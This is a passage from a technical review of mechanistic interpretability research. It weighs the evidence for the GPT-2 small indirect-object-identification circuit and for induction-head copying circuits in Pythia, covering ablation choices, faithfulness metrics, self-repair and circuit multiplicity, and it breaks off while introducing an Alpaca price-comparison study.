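The ablations support the component claim, though not quite in the form that Mechanistic Validity requires. It requires the behaviour to get worse when a component is ablated, but ablating a negative name mover improves it. Wang and colleagues instead checked that removing each head changes the circuit's logit difference, in either direction, once some chosen set of other heads has been removed. All 26 heads changed it by at least 1% of its original value. Even removing a name mover, 9.6, raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11 when 9.9 and 10.0 had already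 been removed. The evidence therefore supports the claim that each of these heads affects the choice of name, which is weaker than the claim that each one helps.

Path patching supports the wiring claim. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output, first patching the direct path from each head to the logits, and found the name movers and negative name movers. They then searched for heads that affect the name movers' queries, which help determine which tokens a head attends to, and found the S-inhibition heads. Repeating the process, they found the duplicate token and induction heads, and then the previous token heads. They tested every candidate head at each step, so the heads with little effect served as controls.

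Support for the function claims is uneven, but it is good for the name movers. The researchers took the model's internal representation of a name, passed it through a head's output-value matrix, and checked whether that name was among the five tokens with the highest resulting logits. It was in the top five more than 95% of the time for all three name movers, and less than 20% of the time for an average head. With the sign of the matrix reversed, the figure for the negative name movers was 98%. These tests use the head's weights, so they do not depend on whether the head was attending to the right name.

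The evidence for the earlier heads comes mostly from where they attend. On random token sequences, heads 0.1 and 3.0 attended to earlier copies of the current token, as duplicate token heads should, but 0.10 did not. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not work out how the induction heads produce the signal that the S-inhibition heads use.

### An experiment on the procedure itself

The best evidence for the algorithm claim is in an appendix, where Wang and colleagues ask what the S-inhibition heads pass on. It could be the name to avoid or the place to avoid. Suppose the base prompt is the usual one and the source prompt swaps the first two names:

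- Base: "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to"
- Source: "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to"

The right answer to both prompts is "Mary". Suppose we run the model on the base prompt but replace the outputs of the four S-inhibition heads with their values from the source prompt. If these heads pass on the name "John", the model should still answer "Mary", because John is the repeated name in both prompts. If they pass on the position where the repeated name first occurred, the replaced outputs should steer the model away from the first name. In the base prompt the first name is Mary, so the model should answer "John".

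Over many prompts, the average logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the model did favour "John". The name also matters, but less. When the source had the same order but unrelated names, the logit difference fell only to 2.45. A simple formula fits all six combinations that the researchers tried:

$$\text{logit difference} \approx 2.31\,p + 0.99\,t$$

Here $p$ is 1 if the signal about place is the original and −1 if it is reversed. The signal about the name, $t$, can take the same values, or 0 for an unrelated name.

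This has the main elements of an interchange intervention, since two candidate procedures predict different answers and the swap distinguishes them. It supports the idea that the model detects a repeat and steers copying away from it. It also counts against the numbered list if we read "remove John" literally, because the value passed between the steps is mostly a position rather than a name. The first step has less support, because none of the experiments tests whether the model compiles a list of names, and no class of heads has that function.

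Wang and colleagues also traced the signal back to the duplicate token and induction heads. Changing the place signal in those heads' outputs did at least 88% as much damage as changing it in the S-inhibition heads, while changing the names but keeping the places did less than 8% as much. The place signal is probably relative, because adding words to the start of the prompt made no difference. But the researchers could not say exactly what the signal is, so nobody could yet write that step as a program that reads and writes the model's activations.

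### 87% of what?

A faithfulness score depends on several choices besides the circuit. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same choices. They then varied the test of the 26-head circuit:

- Ablating the connections outside the circuit, instead of the heads outside it, raised the score.
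- Replacing activations with values from another prompt, instead of averages, lowered it.
- Ablating heads at every word, instead of sparing the positions that the circuit specifies, also lowered it.
- Averaging over more prompts when computing the replacement values raised it.

Some combinations gave scores above 100%, meaning that the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did, and others gave scores below 0%. The test that best matches Wang and colleagues' claim ablates connections and takes positions into account. Its median score was well above 100%.

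The circuit's score also depends on whether the averaging is done before or after the division. Suppose the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1 on two prompts and the circuit has 2 on both. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 80%, while averaging the percentages for each prompt (50% and 200%) gives 125%. Wang and colleagues used the first method, and Miller and colleagues found that the second gave substantially higher scores for the same circuit. They also found that scores on single prompts varied widely, with a few in the tens of thousands of percent. Scores that large can occur when the model's logit difference is close to zero.

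No single number from this range can replace the others, because different ablations measure different things. Miller and colleagues demonstrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which calculates what proportion of the characters so far are the letter x. One connection in it carries only the position of each character. Zero ablation destroys that information, so the connection has to be in the circuit. Swapping in values from another input leaves the information unchanged, because positions are the same in every input, so the connection can be left out. When they judged three automatic search methods against the correct circuit for the ablation in use, all three found it perfectly.

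Mean ablation preserves the information GPT-2 small uses to predict that a name should come next. The 26 heads are therefore a circuit for choosing between two names, given that the model will output a name. Explaining why it outputs a name at all requires another test and probably other heads.

### Backup heads

Path patching had shown that the three name movers had the largest direct effects in ordinary runs, but when Wang and colleagues ablated all three together, the logit difference fell by only 5%. The ablation alone would have suggested that these heads hardly matter, so the researchers searched again and found other heads doing the copying. They kept eight and called them all backup name movers, though before the ablation four had looked like weaker name movers, two had copied both names equally, and two had attended to the subject.

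The negative name movers also became less negative, and head 10.7 began to help. Researchers call this compensation *self-repair*. Wang and colleagues guessed that it comes from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network and so may train it to work without them.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, offer a different explanation, in which nothing new switches on. They take pairs of prompts with opposite answers and vary a component's activation smoothly between its two values. If $m$ is the midpoint of those values and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus the original, the activation at dose $\lambda$ is

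$$a(\lambda) = m - \frac{\lambda}{2}\Delta$$

A dose of 1 is the normal run, 0 removes the difference between the two prompts, and −1 gives the component its value from the partner prompt. Ahmad and colleagues then measure how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer, and find that the contribution roughly follows a straight line:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

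Suppose a later head has $\mathrm{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -0.8$. It contributes 0.2 in a normal run and 1 at a dose of 0. The head responds to the earlier component at the same rate in both runs. Its contribution rises because the ablation removes the signal that was suppressing it, not because the head reacts to the damage. Ahmad and colleagues call a component with a negative $\gamma_r$ a *counterweight*.

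Most of their evidence comes from four larger models that judge statements true or false, where 68 of 81 later components had a slope reliably different from zero. In the GPT-2 circuit, seven of the ten heads that their intervention could reach followed the line, and all seven were counterweights. The researchers claim a linear fit only for doses between −1 and 1, and other smooth curves might fit as well. Still, the line is a better account than backup heads that activate only when others fail, because it predicts how a head will respond to partial damage.

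It also helps explain why zero ablation is unreliable. If a component's activation is 2 on one prompt and 4 on its partner, then $m$ is 3 and $\Delta$ is 2, and setting the activation to zero amounts to a dose of 3. The ablation exaggerates the difference between the prompts instead of removing it.

Self-repair makes it hard to tell whether a list of components is complete. To test their circuit, Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from it and from the full model, then compared how the two performed. The results were similar when they removed random sets or whole classes of heads. But a search for the sets that would make the two differ most found one that left a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the original logit difference, so heads outside the 26 can contribute much of the model's performance on the task.

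Wang and colleagues also built a smaller circuit with 13 of the heads, leaving out all the backup and negative name movers. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's. Judged by faithfulness alone, the smaller circuit would be better, even though it omits heads that lower the right name's logit in every ordinary run.

### Errors and difficult prompts

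GPT-2 small nearly always chooses the right name, so a circuit's average score over all prompts reveals little about the model's mistakes. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, therefore scored circuits separately on the prompts where the model chooses the wrong name. With mean ablation, the 26-head circuit had a faithfulness of 96% by their formula, which also subtracts the score of an empty circuit. The circuit made the same choice as the model on 99.5% of the prompts that the model got right, but on only 15.2% of those that the model got wrong. On the rest of the prompts that the model got wrong, the circuit chose the right name.

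This is a problem for the component claim, and it also affects the algorithm claim. The three-step procedure never makes a mistake on these prompts, because each contains exactly one name that occurs only once. A circuit that corrects most of the model's errors is therefore more like the procedure than like the model. So a circuit can score high on faithfulness by matching the researcher's idea of the task.

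The missing errors are systematic. Zhang and colleagues searched for omitted heads that mattered at particular positions in the prompt, and restored 63 of these head outputs to the circuit. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, this raised the share of errors that the circuit reproduced from 14.2% to 75.1%. Agreement on the other prompts fell by only 0.41 percentage points. Random additions of the same size did worse. In some cases the researchers could trace how a restored head changed the queries of the S-inhibition heads and name movers to produce a particular wrong name. The original heads still selected the name, but the original circuit had left out some of their inputs.

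uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, looked for the prompts on which the circuit does worst. They combined 1,000 ordinary prompts with 1,000 prompts that supplied the replacement activations, and compared the circuit with the model on all million pairs. Their measure was the KL divergence between the two sets of probabilities, which is zero when they are identical. It averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. For a GPT-2 circuit that completes ranges of years, the average was 2.09 and the maximum 5.31.

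The prompts on which the circuit did worst often mentioned a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that heads outside the circuit may be inactive until a prompt mentions a romantic object, but the prompts used only eight objects. The test was stricter than the original claim requires, because KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, while Wang and colleagues set out to explain the choice between two names. The replacement prompts could also mention a different place and object, so some of the divergence may come from information unrelated to the names.

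### 7,561 answers to one question

Miller and colleagues changed how they tested one circuit, while *Explanation Multiplicity* changes how an analyst finds a circuit for the same model and task. It varies seven choices: what the search optimises, how it ablates, which prompts supply the replacement values, how it scores a circuit, what score counts as good enough, how the prompts are worded, and which prompts it samples. Every option comes from a published implementation. One search objective crashed on all its runs, which left 15,840 combinations. No circuit met the threshold in 8,279 of them, and the other 7,561 each produced a claim.

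Fixed computer code turned each circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate it and how large it is, such as "late layers, sparse". The main result is the *flip rate*, the chance that two randomly chosen combinations lead to different statements. If $N$ combinations give a claim and $n_c$ of them give statement $c$, the flip rate is

$$1 - \frac{\sum_c n_c(n_c-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

It was 73.2%, and the maximum possible with nine different statements is about 89%. The median pair of circuits shared 4% of their connections. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) was that the behaviour depends on a large set of connections mainly in early layers. The next most common (28.5%) was that it depends on a small set mainly in late layers.

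Those two statements conflict less than they seem to. The circuits ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. All 2,692 circuits with at least 5,000 connections led to the same statement, which the totals show must have been "early layers, distributed". These circuits account for 87% of the times that statement appeared, so the disagreement about layers comes largely from comparing very large circuits with small ones. A circuit can also have most of its connections in early layers and still need a few late heads. The 26 heads that Wang and colleagues identified range from layer 0 to layer 11.

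To test whether the searches were finding anything, the study compared them with random sets of connections of the same sizes. With all sizes pooled, the random sets looked more consistent, with a flip rate of 67.7%. This was an artefact, because a random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every head and MLP layer and so always leads to the same statement. Between circuits of equal size, the flip rate was 27.5% for those the searches found and 42.3% for the random ones. The searches do find something real, but two analysts who use the same size would still contradict each other about one time in four. Even if analysts agreed on the scoring method, the most influential of the seven choices, the overall flip rate would be 59.4%.

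Many of these are circuits that no careful researcher would publish. Their accuracy rose with size from 51%, about what guessing between two names would achieve, to 95%. A third of the claims came from circuits with only 10 connections. More than half were scored by *comprehensiveness*, which measures how much removing a circuit damages performance. A few vital connections can score well on this measure without being able to do the task themselves. The flip rate therefore combines results for circuits that the model needs with results for circuits that can do the task on their own.

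The study covers only one model and one task, as its author stresses, and a planned repeat on another model had not yet run. All the searches were automatic. They did not retest the 26 heads, which came from a long manual investigation, and the code could not produce statements that described a procedure. The results are strong evidence against treating the output of one automatic search as *the* circuit, but they provide little evidence about whether the name movers copy names.

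### Prompts that strain the procedure

Wang and colleagues used their account to design prompts that should confuse the model. In one, John and Mary go to the store, an extra sentence mentions that Mary had a good day, and the model has to name the person John then gives some milk to. Both names occur twice, so step 2 removes both and leaves the procedure with no name to output.

The model did get worse, favouring the wrong name on 23.4% of these prompts, compared with 0.7% of ordinary ones. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%, so the presence of an extra sentence does not explain the increase. This successful prediction supports the claim that the model relies on detecting repeats. But the model still favoured the right name more than three times out of four, even though the procedure offers no way to choose between the names on these prompts. Either the model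 uses other cues as well or the true procedure treats some repeats differently from others. Wang and colleagues noticed that the S-inhibition heads now attended to the second "Mary" as well as the second "John", but did not investigate further.

Even on the standard prompts, the model may do the task in more than one way. Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, traced a separate circuit for each prompt. Their method starts from the heads that affect the answer. To explain why a head attends where it does, it splits the head's input into contributions from earlier components, each along a particular direction, and removes the most important ones until the attention falls below a threshold. The removed contributions are the *signals* that the head was using. The method then repeats the process for the components that produced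 those signals.

In GPT-2 Small, the circuits fell into two clear groups, one for ABBA prompts and one for BABA. The choice of template made little difference beyond that. The groups shared many signals, but name mover 9.9 received very different signals in each. In the BABA prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads marked "Kelly" with a signal that the researchers' software described as the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of the S-inhibition heads, wrote a matching signal at the end of the prompt, which caused 9.9 to attend to "Kelly". In an ABBA prompt, the correct name comes first, so it can't be the second item, and 9.9 used vaguer cues about sentence structure.

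If that description is correct, the model solves BABA prompts partly by finding the right name, whereas the three-step procedure only eliminates the wrong one. This could still fit the swap experiment, because a signal that the repeated name came first is equivalent to a signal to attend to the second, and head 8.6 may convert one into the other. But the averages reported by Wang and colleagues would then blend two mechanisms. Miller and colleagues also found that the 26-head circuit was consistently more faithful on BABA prompts than on ABBA ones, as one would expect if the model handles the two prompt types differently.

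The evidence for the grouping is stronger than the evidence for its explanation. A language model wrote the descriptions of the signals and a separate judging step checked them. Only 63% of GPT-2 Small's signals had a description that did better than chance, and Franco and colleagues call the interpretations suggestive. They also traced only prompts that the model answered correctly, and picked one representative prompt from each group for the close comparison.

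### How far each claim stands

Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* rates the work "Causally suggestive", close to the next grade, "Mechanistically supported". It gives the work a pass on whether the evidence matches the kind of claim, because Wang and colleagues combined ablations with an analysis of the heads' weights. But its table of evidence has nothing valid in the column for algorithm claims, and the *Case Study* notes below the table that the paper makes such claims anyway, which contradicts the pass.

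Ablations and copying scores don't justify the pass. They establish that certain heads matter and that some of them copy names, but both would be equally true if the model chose the name in some other way. The empty column is also wrong, because it overlooks the swaps of place and name. Mechanistic Validity also states that nobody directly patched the link from the duplicate token heads to the S-inhibition heads, but Wang and colleagues did, which is how they found the duplicate token heads.

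The safest component claim is that the name movers, the S-inhibition heads and the heads that feed them affect which of two names GPT-2 Small ranks higher on these templates. Every retest is consistent with this claim. The evidence doesn't support calling the 26 heads the complete circuit or the only one, and "87%" means little without the details of the ablation.

The algorithm claim is in a similar position, although it has been tested far less. There is good evidence that the model tracks where a repeated name first occurred and directs its copying away from that position. The simpler version, in which the model lists the names and removes the repeated one, goes beyond the evidence and fails on prompts where both names repeat. The swap results that support the position-based version are also averages over both name orders. Scoring each prompt individually, with ABBA and BABA kept separate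 and the model's errors included, would show whether the model uses one procedure for all of them.

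## Copying and matching tokens: one procedure, many component sets

Four of the 26 attention heads behind GPT-2 Small's choice of names are *induction heads*, which find an earlier copy of the current token and use what came after it. They contribute to a longer procedure in the name task, but on repeated text they can predict the next token themselves, because whatever followed a token last time is likely to follow it again. Although this copying procedure is short and well studied, researchers attribute it to very different sets of components.

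### How induction heads copy

Suppose a model has read "red lamp green chair red". Going by repetition, the next word should be "lamp". Elhage and colleagues worked out how transformers with two layers of attention and no MLP layers get there:

1. A *previous-token head* in the first layer adds a mark to each position that identifies the token before it.
2. An induction head in the second layer attends from the current token to the position whose mark matches it, and copies the token there to the output.

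| Position | Token | Mark | Matches the final "red"? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | red | none | no |
| 2 | lamp | after "red" | yes |
| 3 | green | after "lamp" | no |
| 4 | chair | after "green" | no |
| 5 | red | after "chair" | no |

Let $x_j$ be the embedding of the token at position $j$, let $W_{OV}$ be the previous-token head's output-value matrix, and let $W_{QK}$ be the matrix the induction head uses to compare tokens. Leaving out all other heads, position $j$ holds $x_j + W_{OV}\,x_{j-1}$ after the first layer. The induction head's attention score from position $i$ to position $j$ is then

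$$x_i^\top W_{QK}\,(x_j + W_{OV}\,x_{j-1}) = x_i^\top W_{QK}\,x_j + x_i^\top W_{QK}W_{OV}\,x_{j-1}$$

The last term compares the current token with the token before position $j$ and is large when they match. It can't arise in a one-layer transformer, where "lamp" carries no information about the word before it.

The formula also predicts something about the weights. If the two heads work together, the product $W_{QK}W_{OV}$ should be large compared with its two factors:

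$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}W_{OV}\rVert}{\lVert W_{QK}\rVert\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

Here $\lVert\cdot\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Elhage and colleagues call this *K-composition*, because the first head's output enters the second head's keys. In their two-layer model, almost all composition between heads in different layers served to form induction heads. These heads also copied correctly in sequences of random tokens, where memorised phrases do not help.

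This is the copying procedure that Mechanistic Validity gives as its example of a good algorithm claim. Patching backs up the evidence from the weights, because changing the first step's output disrupts the second head's attention, and the circuit also reproduces the behaviour on its own. (The site describes the first step as copying position information backward, but what moves is a token's identity, and it moves forward.)

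The missing test is an interchange intervention, which is easy to design. If a researcher swapped the marks on "lamp" and "chair", the induction head should attend to "chair" and the model should answer "chair". A model that found the first "red" and then moved one place to the right would still answer "lamp".

For larger models, some of the best-known evidence concerns only components. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova ablated a small number of induction heads in two models with 8 and 20 billion parameters. Performance on abstract pattern tasks fell by up to about 32%, close to chance. The heads clearly matter, but this result alone is also consistent with other procedures for matching patterns.

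### Seventy-five circuits for one task

If copying is one procedure, we might expect a search for its circuit to return much the same components each time. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Each prompt contained five random words, a target word, ten more words, and then the first five again. The model had to continue with the target. The researchers varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a fifth condition that drew on all four.

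They found the circuits with ACDC, an automatic method that goes through a model's connections one at a time, replaces the signal on each with its value from a corrupted prompt, and deletes the connection if the output hardly changes. Running it on three fresh datasets for each model and condition produced 75 circuits.

The evidence that the circuits were specialised was weak. In the four larger models, circuits for rarer words tended to be larger, and in all five models circuits from the same band overlapped slightly more than circuits from different bands. In Pythia-1.4B, two circuits from the same band shared 38.5% of their combined connections on average, compared with 36.6% for two from different bands. Most of the variation came from rerunning the search on new examples.

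A *transfer test* then checked whether the differences mattered. The researchers started with the *universal core*, the connections that appeared in all five conditions, and added further connections from one band's circuit. If these handled rare words specifically, they should help much more with rare words than with common ones. The researchers measured

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other conditions}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the band the connections came from}}$$

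In Pythia-1.4B, the added connections raised accuracy by 75.6 percentage points on their own band and 73.3 on the others, a transfer efficiency of 97%. Transfer efficiency was lowest in the smallest model, at 81%. Adding the same number of random connections raised accuracy by only 1 to 3 points.

The test seems to have added every connection outside the universal core, although Bayat Makou and colleagues describe the added connections as those found in only one condition. In every model, the gain equals the gap between the universal core and the full circuit, and a separate analysis in the same paper found that connections unique to one condition contribute almost nothing. The test is still good evidence that the added connections serve all the bands about equally.

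Much of what the universal core lacks is in connections that appear in most but not all conditions. For the four models above 70 million parameters, a core of connections found in at least three of the five conditions closed at least 99% of the accuracy gap. The circuits are also not fully independent. Ablating any one of them left accuracy below 0.5%, so no other circuit remained intact to replace it.

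A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results, with transfer efficiencies of 94% to 99% for bands matched by word length. Only Pythia-410M had a statistically reliable advantage, of 1.9 points, on the band its circuits came from.

### Would the method notice a different mechanism?

The transfer test is informative only if some pairs of circuits fail it. To check whether any do, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules. A cue at the start of the prompt indicated whether the model should copy the word that had followed an earlier occurrence, as in the main task, or ignore the earlier text and answer from a table memorised in training.

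Seven of the models learned both rules. In six of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer damaged copying but not the memorised rule, and ablating the MLP layers had the opposite effect. So before running ACDC, the researchers knew that the rules depended on different components.

For these six models, circuits from different datasets for the same rule transferred almost perfectly and shared 79% of their connections. Circuits for different rules shared 21%, and the transfer efficiency between them was about −6%, so the extra connections for one rule did not help with the other. The method can detect separate mechanisms when one relies on attention and the other on MLP layers, but two copying procedures that use mostly the same heads would be much harder to tell apart.

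### The 85-point gap

The same circuit can also get very different scores depending on which connections the researcher keeps. *Edge-level* scoring keeps only the connections that the search selected. *Source-level* scoring keeps every outgoing connection from any component with at least one selected connection. If a search selects one of a head's 300 outgoing connections, edge-level scoring keeps that one and source-level scoring keeps all 300.

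The universal core of Pythia-1.4B gets about 12% of prompts right under edge-level scoring and about 97% under source-level scoring, a gap of 85 points. In the smallest model, the gap is 22 points. Bayat Makou and colleagues say source-level scoring inflates faithfulness and recommend edge-level scores as the main measure.

That is right for a wiring claim, since most of the 97% comes from connections the circuit leaves out. But source-level scoring is reasonable for a component claim, because it shows that the components in the core can do the task if they keep all their outputs. Edge-level scoring shows that the selected connections between them aren't enough to do it, and neither score identifies a procedure.

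### Interchangeable circuits, unidentified procedure

Bayat Makou and colleagues also replaced the residual stream at the last position with its value from a prompt in another frequency band, then checked whether the model gave that prompt's target. The four larger models did so at least 94% of the time, and swapping across bands instead of within one changed this rate by at most 0.4 points.

These figures come from the layer where swaps worked best. In Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M, this was the last layer, where almost no computation remains, so overwriting everything at the final position is bound to transfer the answer. The swaps show that the models store answers for rare and common words in a compatible form, but they provide little evidence about how the models compute those answers.

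The prompts can't show which procedure the model uses either. All the words before the repeat are different, so a model would find the same target whether it matched only the last repeated word or all five. A prompt such as "red lamp chair, green lamp table, red lamp" would distinguish these procedures, because matching "red lamp" gives "chair", while matching "lamp" alone allows either "chair" or "table".

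The models' attention and weights provide better evidence for induction heads. All 25 heads in Pythia-1.4B that attended from the last position to the target were in the universal core. In the models with more than 70 million parameters, heads with this attention pattern had stronger K-composition with earlier previous-token heads than other heads in the same layers did. This fits the two-step procedure, though nobody intervened on the marks passed between the steps.

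Word frequency affected when the models reached their final prediction, which was 61% to 72% of the way through their layers for common words and 78% to 90% for rare ones. An account of copying that gives only the order of the steps would leave out this difference.

### Changing heads during training

The components that perform a task can also change as a model trains. Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, followed the name task through the training of Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. In Pythia-160M, head 4.6 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens of training and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Other heads took over, and the model's performance held steady.

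To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, Tigges and colleagues used path patching to calculate a ratio for each of three steps:

$$\frac{\text{effect of ablating the named heads}}{\text{effect of ablating every component that could affect the step}}$$

The first ratio covers the heads that write the answer, the second covers the S-inhibition heads' effect on those heads, and the third covers the induction and duplicate-token heads that feed the S-inhibition heads. The ratios were mostly above 50%, and the first was above 70%. They stayed stable after the circuit had formed, even when individual heads changed roles.

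This is good evidence that the wiring between types of head persisted. Tigges and colleagues conclude that the algorithm persisted, but that needs more support because a ratio doesn't show what information a connection carries. But they also required that removing position information from the S-inhibition heads' output hurt performance, which suggests that part of the signal stayed the same too.

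The procedure varied somewhat between models. Pythia-160M had no duplicate-token heads, although other models in the family did. Some heads in GPT-2 Small lowered the logit of the correct name, while the corresponding heads in Pythia helped by lowering the logit of the wrong name.

All of these models come from one family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares three models from different families, each with about a billion parameters, and finds larger differences. In Pythia, ablating the previous-token heads cut accuracy on the name task by 82 points. In OLMo, ablating the same type of head raised accuracy by 6 points, and the task depended on later heads that attend to the subject.

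The study also found that ablating heads with a name mover's attention pattern slightly improved Pythia's accuracy, which seems to conflict with the results of Tigges and colleagues. The results may differ because the studies chose heads differently. Tigges and colleagues accepted a head only if it passed a test of its function and ablating it hurt performance. An attention pattern alone is weaker evidence that a head contributes.

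### When overlap is an accident

Some researchers compare models by counting the components their circuits share. Sheng and Fu (2026) show in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that this can be misleading. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, and compared an ordinary model with one whose training had forced 75% of its weights to zero.

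Sheng and Fu ranked each model's heads by how many of the circuit's connections passed through them and compared the top ten. On proofs that both models solved, the overlap was 66.6%. But many heads had the same score, and the software ordered tied heads by their position in the model. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 2.8%.

If the same 100 heads tie for the ten places in both models, choosing in numerical order gives the same ten heads both times, while choosing at random gives an average of one head in common. The high overlap therefore came mostly from how the heads were numbered.

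Neither the low figure nor the high one shows whether the models use the same procedure. Sheng and Fu traced one example in which information followed a similar path in both models but through different components. A single example can't establish how common this is.

Even genuine overlap between circuits is weak evidence of a shared algorithm when the components are large, because large components can take part in many procedures. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) found that circuits made of whole heads and MLP layers overlap even for unrelated tasks, such as addition and the question-answering benchmark ARC. Circuits made of individual neurons were more specific to their tasks.

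### Closing quotes and brackets

Tasks that seem to require the same procedure can also produce circuits of very different sizes. Somani (2026), in *Towards Verifiable Transformers*, studied two such tasks in a modified model about the size of GPT-2 Small. In one, the model had to choose between a single and a double closing quote, and in the other, between a square and a curly closing bracket. Both tasks require the model to detect the opening symbol and copy its type.

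A circuit with 17 connections chose the right quote on 511 of 512 new prompts. The bracket circuit was right on all 512, but it had 340 connections and included all 144 attention heads. Part of this difference in size comes from requiring perfect accuracy, since an earlier, sparser bracket circuit was right on 255 of 256 new prompts.

Somani describes the quote and bracket tasks as the same algorithm with different alphabets. This describes what the tasks require, but the model may carry them out differently. The results show that similar tasks can differ greatly in how well a small circuit captures them. To show that one algorithm has two implementations, Somani would also have to test the intermediate steps in both tasks.

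For quotes, Somani later built a circuit with only three connections. The selected circuit had two heads, 7.11 and 9.0. Somani replaced their attention patterns with short programs, then further trained only their value and output weights. A new search then dropped head 9.0. An exact check confirmed that the circuit made the right choice on all 1,280 prompts in a fixed list.

Somani installed the algorithm, so both it and its location are known. Somani stresses that the original heads may work differently. Before the replacement, ablating both heads still left 1,256 of the 1,280 choices correct, so the model already had another way to get nearly all of them right.

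### Do the Pythia and GPT-2 results conflict?

*Explanation Multiplicity*, which varied seven analytic choices for GPT-2 Small's name task, rejects the idea that its circuits are interchangeable. Two circuits agreed about 60% of the time on whether a prompt was answered correctly. The study then used Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1-p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if the circuits' errors were unrelated. The result was 0.015, where 0 means no agreement beyond chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Circuits with similar accuracy mostly got different prompts right.

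The corresponding agreement in the Pythia copying study was much higher, at 78% to 93% for models above 70 million parameters, but accurate circuits often agree by chance. In Pythia-1.4B, the circuits were right 88% of the time on average. If their errors were unrelated, two of them would agree on $0.88^2 + 0.12^2$, or 79%, of prompts. The same calculation gives 92% for Pythia-410M, whose circuits were the most accurate.

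The Pythia circuits may therefore be nearly as uncorrelated as the GPT-2 ones. This is a rough estimate from average accuracies, and calculating kappa for each pair would show whether it is right. If it is, the studies differ less in their results than in how they define "interchangeable". Bayat Makou and colleagues use it to mean that a circuit found on one kind of input works about as well on another, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* requires circuits to succeed on the same prompts.

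Neither standard is enough to identify an algorithm. Two circuits that follow the same procedure have a kappa of zero if their errors are random and unrelated. Circuits that make no errors agree on every prompt, even if they follow different procedures.

The studies also differ in the quality of their circuits. ACDC tests each connection by intervening on it, whereas *Explanation Multiplicity* used faster searches that estimate importance from gradients. When Bayat Makou and colleagues tried a gradient-based method on the copying task, its circuits were right only 2% to 15% of the time in the four larger models, compared with 88% to 96% for ACDC circuits of the same size.

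Gradient-based searches can do badly on the name task too. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one such method found GPT-2 circuits with a faithfulness of −0.12 for ABBA prompts and 0.12 for BABA prompts, even when each circuit was tested on the name order used to find it. Many of the circuits in *Explanation Multiplicity* were so small that they performed little better than chance, and such circuits can't agree much beyond chance. But kappa stayed below 0.05 even for the largest circuits, so small size can't fully explain the low agreement.

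Bayat Makou and colleagues varied the words but kept the search method and ablation fixed in their main comparison. *Explanation Multiplicity*, the GPT-2 study, also varied the ablation. Miller and colleagues argue that the type of ablation determines which task a circuit has to perform, so some of the GPT-2 circuits may differ because they perform different tasks.

Finally, copying may be simpler than the name task. The repeated words identify one target, while GPT-2 Small may use different signals to choose a name depending on the order of the names. A transfer test on the name task could distinguish these explanations if it kept the ablation and circuit size fixed, excluded circuits that can't do the task, and tested ABBA and BABA prompts separately.

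## Price comparison in Alpaca: testing an algorithm before locating it

The research on names and copying mostly started with components, but Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) started with algorithms in *Interpretability at Scale*. They wrote down several algorithms for comparing prices, then searched Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter language model made by fine-tuning LLaMA to follow instructions, for activations that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate values.

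### Four algorithms for one question

The prompt told Alpaca to say yes if an item cost between two amounts and no otherwise. With bounds of 1.30 and 8.55 dollars, for example, the answer is yes for 3.50 and no for 9.50. The amounts were random numbers from 0.00 to 9.99. The bounds were 2.50 to 7.50 apart because Alpaca made too many errors when the gap was smaller or larger. With gaps in this range, Alpaca was right 85% of the time.

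Wu and colleagues tested four algorithms:

- *Left boundary*: check whether the price is above the lower bound and store the result, then use it together with the upper bound to answer.
- *Left and right boundary*: check each bound separately, store both results, and say yes if both checks pass.
- *Midpoint distance*: find the midpoint of the bounds, and say yes if the price is no further from it than half the distance between the bounds.
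- *Bracket identity*: store the two bounds together as one value, and compare the price with them at the end.

All four algorithms always give the right answer, so ordinary prompts can't show which one Alpaca uses, but a swap can. Suppose the base prompt has bounds of 2.00 and 6.00 and a price of 1.00, and the source prompt has bounds of 3.00 and 8.00 and a price of 9.00. The answer to both is no, because the first price is too low and the second is too high.

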